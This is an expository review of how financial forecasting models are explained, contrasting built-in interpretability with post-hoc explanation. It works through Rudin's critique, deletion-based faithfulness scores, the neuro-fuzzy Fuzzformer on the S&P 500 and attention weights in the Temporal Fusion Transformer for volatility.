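# Built-in transparency and after-the-fact explanation in neural forecasting: the test case of financial time series

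## What it means to explain a market forecast

A neural forecaster is a neural network that predicts the later values of a series from its earlier ones. Training adjusts the network's weights, which are thousands or millions of internal numbers, until its predictions fit past data. In finance the series may be a share price, a measure of volatility (how widely prices swing), the return on a bond or the flow of buy and sell orders. Such networks can capture relations that a straight-line formula misses, but nobody can find the reason for a forecast by reading the weights. Some researchers therefore build forecasters with a part that a person can read. Others train an opaque network and then run a second procedure to find out what influenced its output.

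People want explanations for different reasons. Arsenault, Wang and Patenaude (2024), in *A Survey of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Financial Time Series Forecasting*, contrast a portfolio manager, who has to decide whether to trust a particular forecast, with a developer, who wants to know which inputs matter across the whole data set. An explanation that sounds right but has little to do with the model's computation could mislead either of them. Faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what determined the model's output, is therefore important to both.

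### Two families of explanation

Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations*, write a forecaster as a function f that takes a table X of the last L observations of C series and returns predictions for the next H time steps. The past data is the look-back window, and H is the horizon. The model is trained to minimize the average squared distance between f(X) and Y, the values that followed. For example, a model that uses sixty days of price and volume for one share to predict the next five days of both takes 120 numbers as input and returns ten.

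Now take a much smaller forecaster, invented for illustration. It predicts next week's return on a share index from last week's return and from the change in a volatility index:

forecast = 0.1 × (last week's return, in %) − 0.2 × (change in the volatility index, in points)

If the index rose 2% last week and the volatility index fell 4 points, the forecast is 0.2 + 0.8 = +1.0%. A reader can see from the sum that falling volatility contributed four fifths of the forecast. This forecaster is interpretable by design because the structure that computes the forecast also explains it.

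A neural network could replace the formula, read sixty days of a dozen series, and also predict +1.0%. An analyst could then blank out the volatility readings and see how far the forecast drops, or compute an attribution, which scores each input's contribution to this one forecast. Both are post-hoc explanations because a separate procedure produces them after training and leaves the model unchanged.

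Arsenault and colleagues classify models by where the explanation comes from, not by how simple the model is. By their definition, a large network with attention weights (numbers that scale parts of its input) is interpretable because the weights arise inside the model. Under the same definition, a plain linear formula becomes a black box if its owner keeps the coefficients secret. The definition is broad enough to include networks whose readable part is a small piece of the calculation. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which is about language models, therefore treats "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs checking, with the same tests that researchers apply to post-hoc methods.

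### Rudin's argument, and a reply

The best-known case for building readable models is Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). If a separate explanation matched the black box everywhere, it would be an equivalent model that people can read, and nobody would need the black box. So an explanation that can't replace the black box must be wrong somewhere, and its user generally can't tell where. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, which Rudin considers enough to undermine trust in both the explanation and the black box.

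Two models can also make the same predictions for different reasons. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so a simple imitation that uses race could reproduce many of the model's predictions, even though the model itself doesn't use race. Similarly, an imitation that uses the returns of oil companies could track a network whose only input is the oil price. Rudin prefers to call such imitations "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

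The argument would matter less if readable models were much weaker, but Rudin denies that they usually are. On structured data with meaningful inputs, simple and complex methods often perform about equally well. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set, but the ability to interpret the results and reprocess the data brought significant gains. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates the resulting rule that nobody should use a black box for decisions that deeply affect lives unless its deployer can prove that no interpretable model reaches similar accuracy. It is much less clear whether long windows of raw prices count as "structured data with meaningful inputs", and this has to be settled case by case.

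A readable model is also a simplification. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, distinguishes the true process in the world, the model that approximates it, and the explanation that approximates the model. A fully readable model has one gap, between itself and the world. A post-hoc explanation adds a second, between itself and the model. The two gaps together may still be smaller than the single gap of a weak but readable model if the black box approximates the world much better. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, describe the same choice as a trade-off between predictive accuracy and descriptive accuracy (how well the interpretation captures what the model learned). They favour readable models where the underlying relationship is fairly simple, and post-hoc methods where only a complex model predicts well.

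This defence doesn't cover every approximation. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, compares two simplifications from science. The ideal gas law assumes that gas particles don't interact, which is false, but at low pressure and high temperature the interactions barely affect the result. A Dutch pollution model assumed that nitrogen from roads spreads only five kilometres, which shifted blame from motorways to farms. Sullivan adopts an account on which a distortion is harmless if it affects only what makes no difference to the outcome, and finds that leading attribution methods often fail this standard. So approximation alone doesn't disqualify an explanation, but proponents of a method still have to show that its errors are harmless. The defence also assumes that the black box predicts better, which is a large assumption in markets.

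### Three questions inside the word "explain"

"Falling volatility drove the forecast up" is a claim about the model, which is different from claiming that falling volatility drives the index up in the market. A third question is whether a portfolio manager can use either claim. Murdoch and colleagues call these three concerns descriptive accuracy, predictive accuracy and relevancy. Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, make them the lowest tier of a five-tier grading scheme and warn that fragile explanations create a false sense of security.

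The first two questions can have different answers even when calculating attributions. For example, a model might receive both Treasury yields and bank-share returns but give the bank shares a weight of zero. One way to score an input is to set it to a baseline value and measure how much the forecast changes. Under this rule bank shares get no credit, which accurately describes the model. Another way is to measure how the expected forecast changes once the analyst learns the bank-share return. Bank shares now get credit because they carry information about yields, even though the model doesn't use them. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concludes that neither rule is right in general and that the choice depends on the use. Specialists still disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that one group recommends the baseline rule for almost everything, while another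 rejects it for risk management because it tests the model on combinations of inputs that never occur.

Arsenault and colleagues observe that a portfolio manager gains little from scores for engineered inputs with no financial meaning, or from a long list of inputs that all matter equally. They suggest grouping inputs into themes such as volatility and momentum, which makes the explanation easier to read but a little less detailed about the model.

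### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is plausible if it seems convincing to a person. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as independent of whether the model was right and whether the interpretation is faithful. A note reading "the model forecasts a fall because interest rates rose" would often convince many investors, even when the network's output hardly depended on rates.

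Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness. People who need an explanation don't already understand the model, so they can only judge how well the explanation fits their expectations. Better decisions by users don't prove faithfulness either. They imagine a text classifier whose "explanation" highlights random meaningful words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with the classifier's computation. A trading desk might benefit from a similar warning without learning why the model made its forecast.

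They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation that simplifies will fail on some input, so a single counter-example proves little. It is more useful to establish how faithful a method is, for which models and over which inputs. For a market forecasting model, those inputs should include both calm weeks and crises.

### Measuring faithfulness by deletion

If an explanation names the inputs that mattered, removing them should change the output, and keeping only them should nearly preserve it. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a set of tests for language models, turned this idea into two measures. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's confidence after deletion of the named words. Sufficiency is the drop when only those words remain. Zheng and colleagues carry both over to forecasting, where the quantity of interest is how far the forecast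 moves, and they scale each movement by the one that follows from masking every input. For a single predicted number:

comprehensiveness = |full forecast − forecast without the named inputs| ÷ |full forecast − forecast with everything masked|

sufficiency = |full forecast − forecast from the named inputs alone| ÷ |full forecast − forecast with everything masked|

The combined score is comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, because high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are good. The table shows this calculation for the two invented forecasters. In both cases the named inputs are the volatility readings, and masking an input means setting it to zero in the formula.

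| | Neural network | Two-input formula |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast from all inputs | +1.0% | +1.0% |
| Forecast with everything masked | 0% | 0% |
| Forecast without the named inputs | +0.2% | +0.2% |
| Forecast from the named inputs alone | +0.7% | +0.8% |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Sufficiency | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Score | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The network's full forecast is 1.0 point. Deleting the volatility readings lowers it by 0.8, to 0.2, while keeping only those readings lowers it by 0.3, to 0.7. The two partial forecasts add up to 0.9. The remaining 0.1 appears only when the network receives volatility and the other inputs together, so a plain list of important inputs cannot show it.

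The formula scores only 0.6, even though its explanation is exact, because last week's return supplied a fifth of the forecast and wasn't on the list. The loss is larger when influence is spread over more inputs. If a linear model draws equally on 100 inputs, all pushing the forecast the same way, naming any twenty of them gives a comprehensiveness of 0.2, a sufficiency of 0.8 and a score of −0.6, however accurate the coefficients are. Naming all 100 gives a perfect score of 1.0, but that score is worthless. The score therefore depends on how concentrated the influence is as well as on whether the explanation is true, and comparisons make sense only between lists of equal length. It also depends on what replaces a deleted value, because a careless replacement can give the model a combination of inputs that could not occur in a real market.

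### Why markets are a hard test

The simplest baseline for price forecasting is the naive forecast, which predicts that the next price will equal the last one. It is hard to beat because traders act on what they can predict. If past prices clearly showed that a share would rise tomorrow, buyers would push its price up today. The weak form of the efficient-market hypothesis, which holds that prices quickly absorb the information in past prices, is based on this reasoning.

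The naive forecast, which predicts that tomorrow's level will equal today's, can also appear very accurate. Suppose an index typically strays 10% from its average level over a test period and typically moves 1% a day. The naive forecast then accounts for 1 − (1/10)², or 99%, of the variation in the level, with no information about whether the index will rise or fall. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* (García-García, Hidalgo and Sandubete, 2025) reviews work in which the latest values carried far more weight than distant ones and interprets the pattern as consistent with efficient markets, but a network that had merely learned to copy the last price would produce the same attributions.

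Any signal that remains is likely to be weak. A forecast whose correlation with daily returns is 0.1 accounts for only 1% of their variance. If forecasts and returns both follow bell curves centred on zero, the forecast gets the direction right on about 53 days in 100. Distinguishing this from chance, at the usual standard of two standard errors, takes about a thousand trading days, or four years. The relation may not last that long. García-García and colleagues describe how the "value" factor, a measure of how cheap a share is, could raise a network's forecasts during a recovery but have no effect, or lower them, in a liquidity crisis. An explanation that was right about the market in one period may therefore describe a relation that no longer exists.

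Economic inputs also move together. García-García and colleagues give the example of inflation and interest rates, where a standard attribution method can credit interest rates with part of inflation's effect. The credit each input receives therefore depends on the attribution method as well as the model.

Oh concedes that researchers rarely have a ground-truth explanation to compare with. When an index rises 1%, the next day's newspapers give plausible reasons that nobody can verify. Sanchez and Yu ask for trials on realistic synthetic data, where the experimenter has planted the true relation. Such trials can expose a bad explanation method, but they cannot show that real markets follow a similar relation.

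Faithfulness is therefore of limited help to someone deciding whether to trust a forecast. If we shuffle the returns in a training set so that they bear no relation to the inputs, fitting the two-input formula will still produce coefficients, because any finite sample contains chance patterns. The formula's forecasts will still split exactly into a part from volatility and a part from last week's return. Its deletion scores may be excellent, because comprehensiveness and sufficiency do not use the realised return Y. The explanation accurately describes a formula fitted to noise. Murdoch and colleagues note more generally that when a model fits the underlying relations poorly, information extracted from it is unlikely to describe those relations accurately.

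A faithful explanation can still give a reason to distrust a model. It might show that an impressive price model copies yesterday's close, or that a volatility forecast depends on one input that has just stopped behaving as it used to. Reasons to trust a model have to come first from out-of-sample results that beat the naive forecast on data from after the training period.

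## Fuzzy rules inside a network: the Fuzzformer on the S&P 500

A single linear formula, such as the one that forecasts a share index from two inputs, applies the same weights in calm markets and in crises. A fuzzy system uses several simple formulas, ties each to a type of market, and blends their forecasts according to how closely current conditions match each type. If people can understand both the conditions and the formulas, they can follow a forecast from start to finish. Ožbot, Škrjanc and Štruc (2025) place such a system on top of a neural network in *A Neuro-Fuzzy System for Interpretable Long-Term Stock Market Forecasting*. They call it the Fuzzformer and apply it to the S&P 500, an index of large US companies.

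### Fuzzy sets and fuzzy rules

A fuzzy set, which Lotfi Zadeh introduced in 1965, contains each value to a degree between 0 and 1, whereas an ordinary set either contains a value or doesn't. Fuzzy sets suit traders' rules of thumb, which use vague words like "strong" and "too far". Wang (2014), in *Dynamical Models of Stock Prices Based on Technical Trading Rules Part I*, turns several of these rules into equations. Under one rule, traders buy when a short-term average of the price rises above a longer-term average, and buy more when the gap is wider. If the gap becomes very wide, they sell a little, because the share may have risen too far.

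Wang measures the gap as x, the logarithm of the ratio of the two averages, which is close to the percentage difference. The fuzzy set "positive small" then has this definition:

membership in "positive small" = 1 − |x − w| ÷ w, for x between 0 and 2w, and 0 elsewhere

The constant w sets what counts as a small gap. With w = 1%, a gap of 1% is fully small. A gap of 1.4% is small to degree 0.6 and medium to degree 0.4, because the set "positive medium" has its centre at 2%. The rules set a purchase worth 10% of the trader's buying power for a small gap and 40% for a medium one, so the blended order is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 40% = 22%. From 3% upwards the gap is fully large, and the order becomes a sale of 20%. Seven rules cover every gap from large negative to large positive, and a trader who thinks 1% is not a small gap can change w.

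Such clarity doesn't make prices predictable. Wang simulated a price driven by orders from the seven rules. The resulting series contained no randomness, but they were chaotic and looked much like a random walk, in which past prices don't help predict the next change.

Wang's rules end in a phrase such as "buy small", and specialists call them Mamdani rules. A Takagi-Sugeno rule ends in a formula:

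IF the market state resembles cluster i, THEN use linear model i

Tan, Cao and Quek (2024), in *FE-RNN*, summarize the usual view that Takagi-Sugeno systems are more precise and Mamdani systems are easier to interpret. The Fuzzformer uses Takagi-Sugeno rules.

### From expert rules to neuro-fuzzy forecasters

Alonso, Castiello and Mencar, in *Interpretability of Fuzzy Systems*, divide the field's history into three periods. Until about 1990, experts wrote most rules by hand, and researchers assumed that people could read them. In the 1990s researchers began to extract rules from data, which made the systems more accurate but the rules extremely complicated. Since 2000 they have tried to balance accuracy and interpretability. Alonso and colleagues conclude that fuzzy sets alone don't make a model interpretable.

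Neuro-fuzzy systems, which come from the data-driven line of work, build fuzzy rules into a neural network so that training can adjust them. In *Stock Market Prediction Using Natural Language Processing*, Mane and Kandasamy (2022) mention two such trading systems from 2011. One added Elliott wave theory, which looks for recurring wave patterns in prices, and the other added reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and reward. In any neuro-fuzzy system, rules from the training period may not cover what the market does later. Xie, Rajan and Chai (2022) worked on this weakness in *An interpretable Neural Fuzzy Hammerstein-Wiener network for stock price prediction*.

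Some recent hybrids forecast with the network and use the rules only to explain the result. In the system of Tan and colleagues, a recurrent network (one that processes a series step by step) calculates the forecast of an index, and the system then looks up the fuzzy rules that match the network's inputs and output. Tan and colleagues report a correlation of about 99% between forecast and actual index prices, but the naive forecast can reach a similar figure on price levels. *Learning and processing framework using Fuzzy Deep Neural Network for trading* (Kan, Cao and Quek, 2024) uses a similar design and ranks the rules by importance. The rules in both systems are close to a post-hoc explanation, because the forecast doesn't depend on them. The Fuzzformer has a better claim to be interpretable by design, since it uses its rules to calculate the forecast.

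### How the Fuzzformer calculates a forecast

In its basic setting, the Fuzzformer predicts the next 30 closing values of the S&P 500 from the last 60 values of four series. These are the S&P 500 itself, the VIX (an index of the volatility that option prices imply), the gold price and the yield on five-year US Treasury debt.

The table first goes through two layers of an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a recurrent network that carries a running summary from one time step to the next. Two attention layers then combine the summary at each time step with the others, using learned weights. Further layers compress the result into a point Z with two coordinates, which serves as the market state. Together these layers form the encoder, which also produces a separate input for the linear models in the rules.

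There are 16 rules. Each has a cluster, which is a bell-shaped region of the two-dimensional space with a centre μ and a matrix Σ that describes its width and tilt. The weight of rule i depends on the squared distance from Z to its cluster:

d²ᵢ = (Z − μᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (Z − μᵢ)

weight of rule i = exp(−d²ᵢ) ÷ [exp(−d²₁) + … + exp(−d²₁₆)]

The matrix makes distance relative to the cluster's width in each direction. If an untilted cluster has a width of 2 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, a point 1 unit from its center along the first and 0.5 along the second has a squared distance of (1/2)² + (0.5/1)² = 0.5.

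Each rule also has its own ARIX model, short for autoregressive integrated model with exogenous input. "Integrated" means it forecasts changes rather than levels. "Autoregressive" means it calculates the next change from the last p changes, with one coefficient for each. The exogenous input is the number from the encoder. The model forecasts one step, appends the result to the series and repeats until it reaches the horizon. The Fuzzformer's forecast is the weighted sum of the 16 forecasts.

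The following invented case assumes that only three rules have any noticeable weight.

| Rule | Squared distance | exp(−d²) | Weight | Rule's forecast | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.607 | 0.72 | +1.0% | +0.72% |
| B | 1.5 | 0.223 | 0.26 | −0.5% | −0.13% |
| C | 4.0 | 0.018 | 0.02 | +0.2% | +0.00% |
| Total | | 0.848 | 1.00 | | +0.59% |

At this level the explanation is exactly faithful. Rule A raised the forecast, rule B lowered it slightly, and the contributions add up to the output.

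### What the training losses do

A training loss is a quantity that training tries to make small. Ožbot and colleagues use four:

- The forecast loss is the squared difference between predicted and actual values.
- The clustering loss is the squared distance from each market state to the cluster centres, with most weight on the nearest clusters. It makes the states gather around the centres.
- The overlap loss grows as two clusters come to resemble each other, which keeps the rules distinct.
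- The balance loss grows when some rules handle much more of the data than others.

Only the forecast loss relates to predicting the market. The other losses make the clusters tidy, but not necessarily meaningful. With 16 rules, the balance loss favours each rule covering about 6% of the data. Real market conditions are not equally common, and a type of crisis that makes up 2% of the sample would tend to share a rule with quieter periods. So there is little reason to expect each cluster to match a condition that an economist would recognize.

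Ožbot and colleagues also train the linear models on a "winner-takes-all" basis. For each training example, only the rule with the largest weight makes a forecast, so every rule has to forecast well by itself, and a reader can judge the rules one at a time. But the finished model's formula blends all the rules. In the invented case, training would use rule A's forecast of +1.0%, while the user would receive the blended forecast of +0.59%. If the index then rose by 1.0%, the training error would be zero, although the blended forecast was 0.41 points too low. The mismatch matters less when one rule has nearly all the weight, but Ožbot and colleagues don't report how often that happens.

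### The S&P 500 experiment

The data run from January 2001 to January 2023. Ožbot and colleagues scaled each series to between 0 and 1 and used 80% of the data for training, 10% for choosing settings (validation) and 10% for testing. They measured accuracy by the root mean squared error (RMSE), the typical size of an error, with extra weight on large ones. On this scale, an RMSE of 0.03 is about 3% of the range between the lowest and highest index values.

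They compared the Fuzzformer with LSTMs and with ARIMA, a classic linear model that uses only past values of the S&P 500 itself. ARIMA doesn't learn from the long training period, because it re-estimates its coefficients from each look-back window. The "Auto" version selects its settings automatically. The table gives the RMSE on the test data for each combination of look-back window and horizon.

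| Model | Window 60, horizon 30 | Window 150, horizon 30 | Window 150, horizon 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto ARIMA (p = 4) | 0.0313 | 0.0320 | 0.0441 |
| ARIMA (p = 30) | 0.0311 | 0.0355 | 0.0462 |
| Fuzzformer (p = 2) | 0.0324 | 0.0333 | 0.0452 |
| Fuzzformer (p = 4) | 0.0369 | 0.0338 | 0.0462 |
| Fuzzformer (p = 30) | 0.0321 | 0.0336 | 0.0442 |
| LSTM, 1 layer | 0.0797 | 0.0981 | 0.1181 |
| LSTM, 3 layers | 0.1436 | 0.1536 | 0.1683 |

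The Fuzzformer's errors are far smaller than those of the LSTMs, but an ARIMA model has the lowest error in every column. Its margins are small, and without repeated training runs nobody can tell whether they are due to chance.

The Fuzzformer had about two decades of data, three extra series, an attention network and 16 rules, yet its errors were about as large as those of the low-order ARIMA. Ožbot and colleagues observe that this ARIMA mostly forecasts a constant, except when the whole window shows a pronounced trend. A constant close to the last value is nearly the naive forecast, which they didn't include as a benchmark. The Fuzzformer's rules may still have captured something, since RMSE favours cautious forecasts and may not reflect a modest ability to predict direction, but the experiment gives no evidence that they did. *Interpretable approaches for financial time series forecasting*,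 a University of Tartu thesis, reports a similar result for another neuro-fuzzy model, whose stock price forecasts were on a par with ARIMA and the naive forecast.

Ožbot and colleagues attribute the poor results of the LSTMs to overfitting, or learning accidents of the training data. The training errors don't fit this explanation very well. An overfitted network usually has a low training error, but with a window of 60 the LSTMs had training errors of 0.0121 and 0.0124, against 0.0095 for the Fuzzformer with p = 30. Another possible cause is that the Fuzzformer's linear models add changes to the last known value, while the LSTMs appear to output the index level directly. If the split followed date order, the test period began in late 2020, when the index was well above any level in the training period, so a network that outputs levels would have had to extrapolate. Testing an LSTM that forecasts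 changes would show how much of the Fuzzformer's advantage comes from its rules.

### Whether a person can read the rules

A rule in the Fuzzformer has the form "IF Z is near (0.8, −1.3), THEN use linear model 7". The coordinates are unnamed, so being near that point might mean high volatility, falling yields or some mixture of all four series over 60 time steps. To find out, an analyst would have to explain the LSTM and attention layers with a post-hoc method, which an interpretable design is supposed to make unnecessary. The THEN part has the same problem to a lesser extent, because one input to each linear model is also an unnamed number from the encoder.

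The linear models are also long. With p = 30, the 16 rules contain 480 coefficients on past changes. Reducing p to 2 leaves 32 coefficients and raises the test error in the basic setting only from 0.0321 to 0.0324, so much shorter rules would have been almost as accurate on these data.

Alonso and colleagues collect proposed criteria for readable fuzzy systems. A rule base should contain few rules, and few of them should be active at once. Each rule should dominate in its own region, the fuzzy sets should be easy to tell apart, and their labels should mean something to the reader. The Fuzzformer meets the structural criteria reasonably well. It has 16 rules, the overlap loss separates the clusters, and winner-takes-all training makes each rule responsible for its own region. All 16 rules contribute to every forecast because the exponential never reaches zero, but most contributions are probably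 negligible. The fuzzy sets have no labels, so the Fuzzformer fails the criterion that labels be meaningful.

Another criterion is that every input should activate at least one rule strongly, usually to a degree of 0.5 or more. The Fuzzformer's formula hides violations because it rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose an unprecedented market raises the three squared distances in the invented case from 0.5, 1.5 and 4 to 20.5, 21.5 and 24. Before rescaling, the activation of rule A falls from 0.61 to about one billionth. After rescaling, the weights are still 0.72, 0.26 and 0.02. A user who sees only the weights would think the market was familiar. Showing the smallest distance next to the weights would solve this problem.

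It is less certain that meeting the criteria helps people. *Assessing the Interpretability of Fuzzy Rule Bases* (Pontoizeau, Caillière and colleagues, 2025) reports a user study in which some criteria from the literature made rules significantly easier to interpret, while others mattered less than expected. Sabbatini (2026) argues in *A Parametric Model of Cognitive Complexity for Symbolic Knowledge-Based Decision Systems* that people find a threshold on one variable easier to process than a fuzzy condition or one that combines several variables. The Fuzzformer's conditions are fuzzy and combine two unnamed variables.

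Ožbot and colleagues did not test whether the rules are faithful to the model or try them with users. They illustrate the rules with one forecast, in which the model predicts a rebound after a market fall, and they leave further interpretable mechanisms to future work. Some tests would be easy to run. In the invented example, removing rule A and rescaling the other two weights changes the forecast from +0.59% to −0.45%, which confirms that rule A mattered. Replacing the VIX readings with typical values and checking whether the rule weights change would be more informative, because it would begin to connect the rules to the market.

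### Named conditions and the number of rules

Older systems avoid the naming problem by applying fuzzy sets directly to market indicators, but the number of rules can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. If every input can be low, medium or high, and each combination needs its own rule, four inputs require 3⁴ = 81 rules and ten require 59,049. The Fuzzformer needs only 16 because it first compresses 240 numbers into two, but those two numbers no longer have the names of the original inputs.

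Nguyen and Le (2014), in *A two-stage architecture for stock price forecasting by combining SOM and fuzzy-SVM*, kept the names of the inputs. Their system has five: the distance of the price from its 100-day average, and the percentage price changes over 5, 10, 15 and 20 days. It predicts the change over the next five days. They first divided the data into clusters and trained a support vector machine on each. A support vector machine predicts by comparing a new case with selected training examples, and Nguyen and Le turned each of those examples into a fuzzy rule. A more accurate machine tends to need more examples and therefore more rules, which they acknowledge makes the rules harder for experts to understand.

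The Fuzzformer's published rules for the S&P 500 show that names aren't enough either. Two of the five rules have almost identical conditions. The centres of their fuzzy sets differ by at most 0.02 on any input, while the sets are about 0.1 wide. Yet one rule forecasts +0.57 and the other −0.38, in the system's scaled units. A market state that matches the second rule perfectly also matches the first to degree 0.97, and blending the two gives a forecast of about +0.09. Someone who read only the best-matching rule would therefore expect a fall when the combined forecast is a small rise.

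These rules had no demonstrable forecasting skill. On the S&P 500, the forecasts got the direction right in about 53% of 200 test observations, which is less than one standard error above chance. Their mean squared error was 1.08 times the variance of the actual values, so always forecasting the average of the test period would have done slightly better. The ratio was also above 1 for IBM, Apple and the Dow Jones index. The support vector machines without rules were no better, so the translation into rules didn't reduce accuracy.

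Pruning can limit the number of rules while keeping the names. In *Interpretable fuzzy systems for forward osmosis desalination* (2025), experts defined the fuzzy sets, and the researchers removed rules that were rarely strongly active. The resulting system was about as accurate as one whose rules came from clustering. But desalination follows stable physical laws, so experts may find it harder to choose useful categories for a market.

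Researchers can also measure how readable the rules are and how well they represent the model. Innerebner, Bartl and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Behavioral Patterns in News Recommendations Using Fuzzy Neural Networks*, did both for a network that predicts which news articles people will click. Its conditions have names, such as "older than one day". To extract simple true-or-false rules, they discarded all connections below a chosen strength. They measured readability by counting the logical operators in the rules, and checked how well the rules represented the network by comparing how the two ranked articles. Several extracted rules were true of every article, so they were readable but uninformative.

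Their experiments also show that accuracy is a poor guide to readability. When they removed a training term that discourages the network from learning similar clauses, the average number of operators in the extracted rules rose from 91 to 2,475. The chance that the network ranked a clicked article above an unclicked one fell only from 69.2% to 68.7%.

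## Attention weights: the Temporal Fusion Transformer on stock-market volatility

The Fuzzformer uses attention only as a step towards its rules, but other forecasters offer the attention weights themselves as the explanation. The best known is the Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT), which was tested on stock-market volatility, among other data, in *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting* (Lim, Arık and colleagues, 2019). Its weights show how much each past day and input variable counts at one stage of the calculation, but not necessarily how much each counts in the finished forecast. Most of the evidence on how much they count in the finished forecast comes from outside finance.

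### Attention as a weighted average

An attention layer receives a vector (a list of numbers) for every time step and returns weighted averages. From each step's vector the network calculates a query, a key and a value. To produce the output for one step, it compares that step's query with the key of every step n:

score of step n = (query · keyₙ) ÷ √d

weight of step n = exp(scoreₙ) ÷ [exp(score₁) + … + exp(score_N)]

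output = weight₁ × value₁ + … + weight_N × value_N

The dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding the results, and d is the number of entries in each vector. Like the Fuzzformer's rule weights, attention weights are positive and add up to 1. If there are only two days, with scores of 2.2 and 0, their weights are 0.9 and 0.1.

The weights depend on the data, so they differ from one forecast to the next. An analyst can plot them over the look-back window to see which days have large weights.

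### The readable parts of the TFT

The TFT has a second set of weights, for variables. At each time step, a small network takes all the inputs and computes a weight for each one, again positive and adding up to 1. Each input also passes through its own small network, and the TFT uses the weights to compute a weighted sum of the results. It does this separately for three groups of inputs: fixed facts such as a stock index's region, past observations such as returns, and calendar variables whose future values are known.

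The combined vectors then go through an LSTM, the type of recurrent network that the Fuzzformer also uses, and after that through a single attention layer. Attention layers usually have several "heads", each with its own weights and its own values. If one head gives yesterday a weight of 0.5 and another gives it 0.1, the average of 0.3 has no clear meaning, because the two weights multiply different values. Lim and colleagues therefore make all heads share the same values. For two heads with weight tables A₁ and A₂ and shared values V:

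½ × (A₁V + A₂V) = [½ × (A₁ + A₂)] × V

The average weight of 0.3 is now exactly the number that multiplies yesterday's value. This improvement made no difference on the volatility data, because the best settings had only one attention head.

The forecast doesn't depend only on the attention block, because a skip connection carries the LSTM's output around it and learned gates control how much the block adds. The TFT uses the result to calculate the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of each future value. A risk manager would care most about the 90th percentile, which volatility should exceed only one time in ten.

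### Accuracy on volatility

Lim and colleagues applied the TFT to the daily realized volatility of 31 stock indices, a measure of how much each index moved during the day. The model used the past 252 trading days, about a year, to predict volatility for the next five. Its other inputs were daily returns, the region, calendar variables and a count of days since the start of the data. They trained the model on data from 2000 to 2015, chose its settings using data from 2016 and 2017, and tested it on data from January 2018 to June 2019.

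The TFT had the lowest error of the five networks in the test. For the median forecast, MQRNN's loss was 7% higher than the TFT's, ConvTrans's 20% higher and DeepAR's 28% higher. For the 90th percentile, the TFT had a loss of 0.020, compared with 0.021 for the next two networks and 0.024 for ConvTrans and DeepAR. But ConvTrans and DeepAR require the future values of every input. Lim and colleagues replaced the unknown ones with the last available value, which may explain part of these two networks' higher losses.

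All the rivals were neural networks. The usual yardstick for realized volatility is the heterogeneous autoregressive model (HAR), which *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) calls the dominant benchmark. HAR is a linear formula with three inputs:

forecast = a + b₁ × (last day's volatility) + b₂ × (average of the last week) + b₃ × (average of the last month)

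A reader can see directly from the HAR formula how much each past day counts. If b₁, b₂ and b₃ were 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the last day would have a total coefficient of 0.4 + 0.3/5 + 0.2/22 ≈ 0.47, and a day three weeks ago would have 0.2/22 ≈ 0.01. The formula is also hard to beat on accuracy. In the 2026 comparison, a large pretrained network called Sundial was only about as accurate as a logarithmic version of HAR at the one-day horizon.

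Two later studies compared the TFT with more traditional models. *Comparing Deep Learning Models for the Task of Volatility Prediction* (2023) covers two US stock indices, gold, silver and oil. The TFT was the most accurate model in most cases, ahead of the naive forecast and of GARCH, a standard model that calculates today's variance from recent variances and squared errors. Frank (2023), in *Forecasting Realized Volatility in Turbulent Times using Temporal Fusion Transformers*, predicted the weekly and monthly volatility of 355 US shares. The TFT significantly outperformed GARCH, an LSTM and random forests (averages of many decision trees), but only with enough training data, which Frank obtained by pooling companies. The TFT therefore seems to have skill at forecasting volatility, which makes its weights worth examining. But neither study lists HAR among its benchmarks, so they don't settle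 whether the TFT forecasts better than HAR, a formula with four readable coefficients.

### Even attention over a year of past days

Lim and colleagues averaged the attention weights over all test forecasts for each of four data sets. On hourly electricity use and road traffic, the weights had clear peaks at daily intervals. On grocery sales, the weights had a weaker weekly pattern and were largest for the last few days. These patterns are plausible because they match what people know about electricity, traffic and shopping.

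For volatility, the average weight was instead about the same for every past day, roughly 0.4% per day in a 252-day window. Lim and colleagues compare this to a moving average that smooths out noise and extracts the trend over the year.

A risk manager could easily misread such a plot as showing that a day eleven months ago matters as much as yesterday. HAR works well because it emphasizes recent days, and the TFT probably emphasizes them too, but through components other than attention. The LSTM comes before the attention layer and can carry recent volatility forward, and the skip connection takes that information around the attention layer. In an ablation that supports this reading, Lim and colleagues replaced the LSTM with simple position markers, and the loss on volatility rose so much that they call local processing critical for forecasting volatility.

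An even average can also hide uneven weights in individual forecasts. If every forecast put all its weight on one past day, but the day's position varied at random, the average would still be flat. Lim and colleagues looked for such variation by measuring how far the weights on each date were from their average pattern:

distance = √(1 − Σ √(pₙ × qₙ))

Here pₙ is the average weight of position n and qₙ is its weight on the date in question. The distance is 0 when the two patterns are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. If four positions normally have weights of 0.25 each, but on one date have weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the distance is 0.33. Lim and colleagues treated distances above 0.3 as significant changes.

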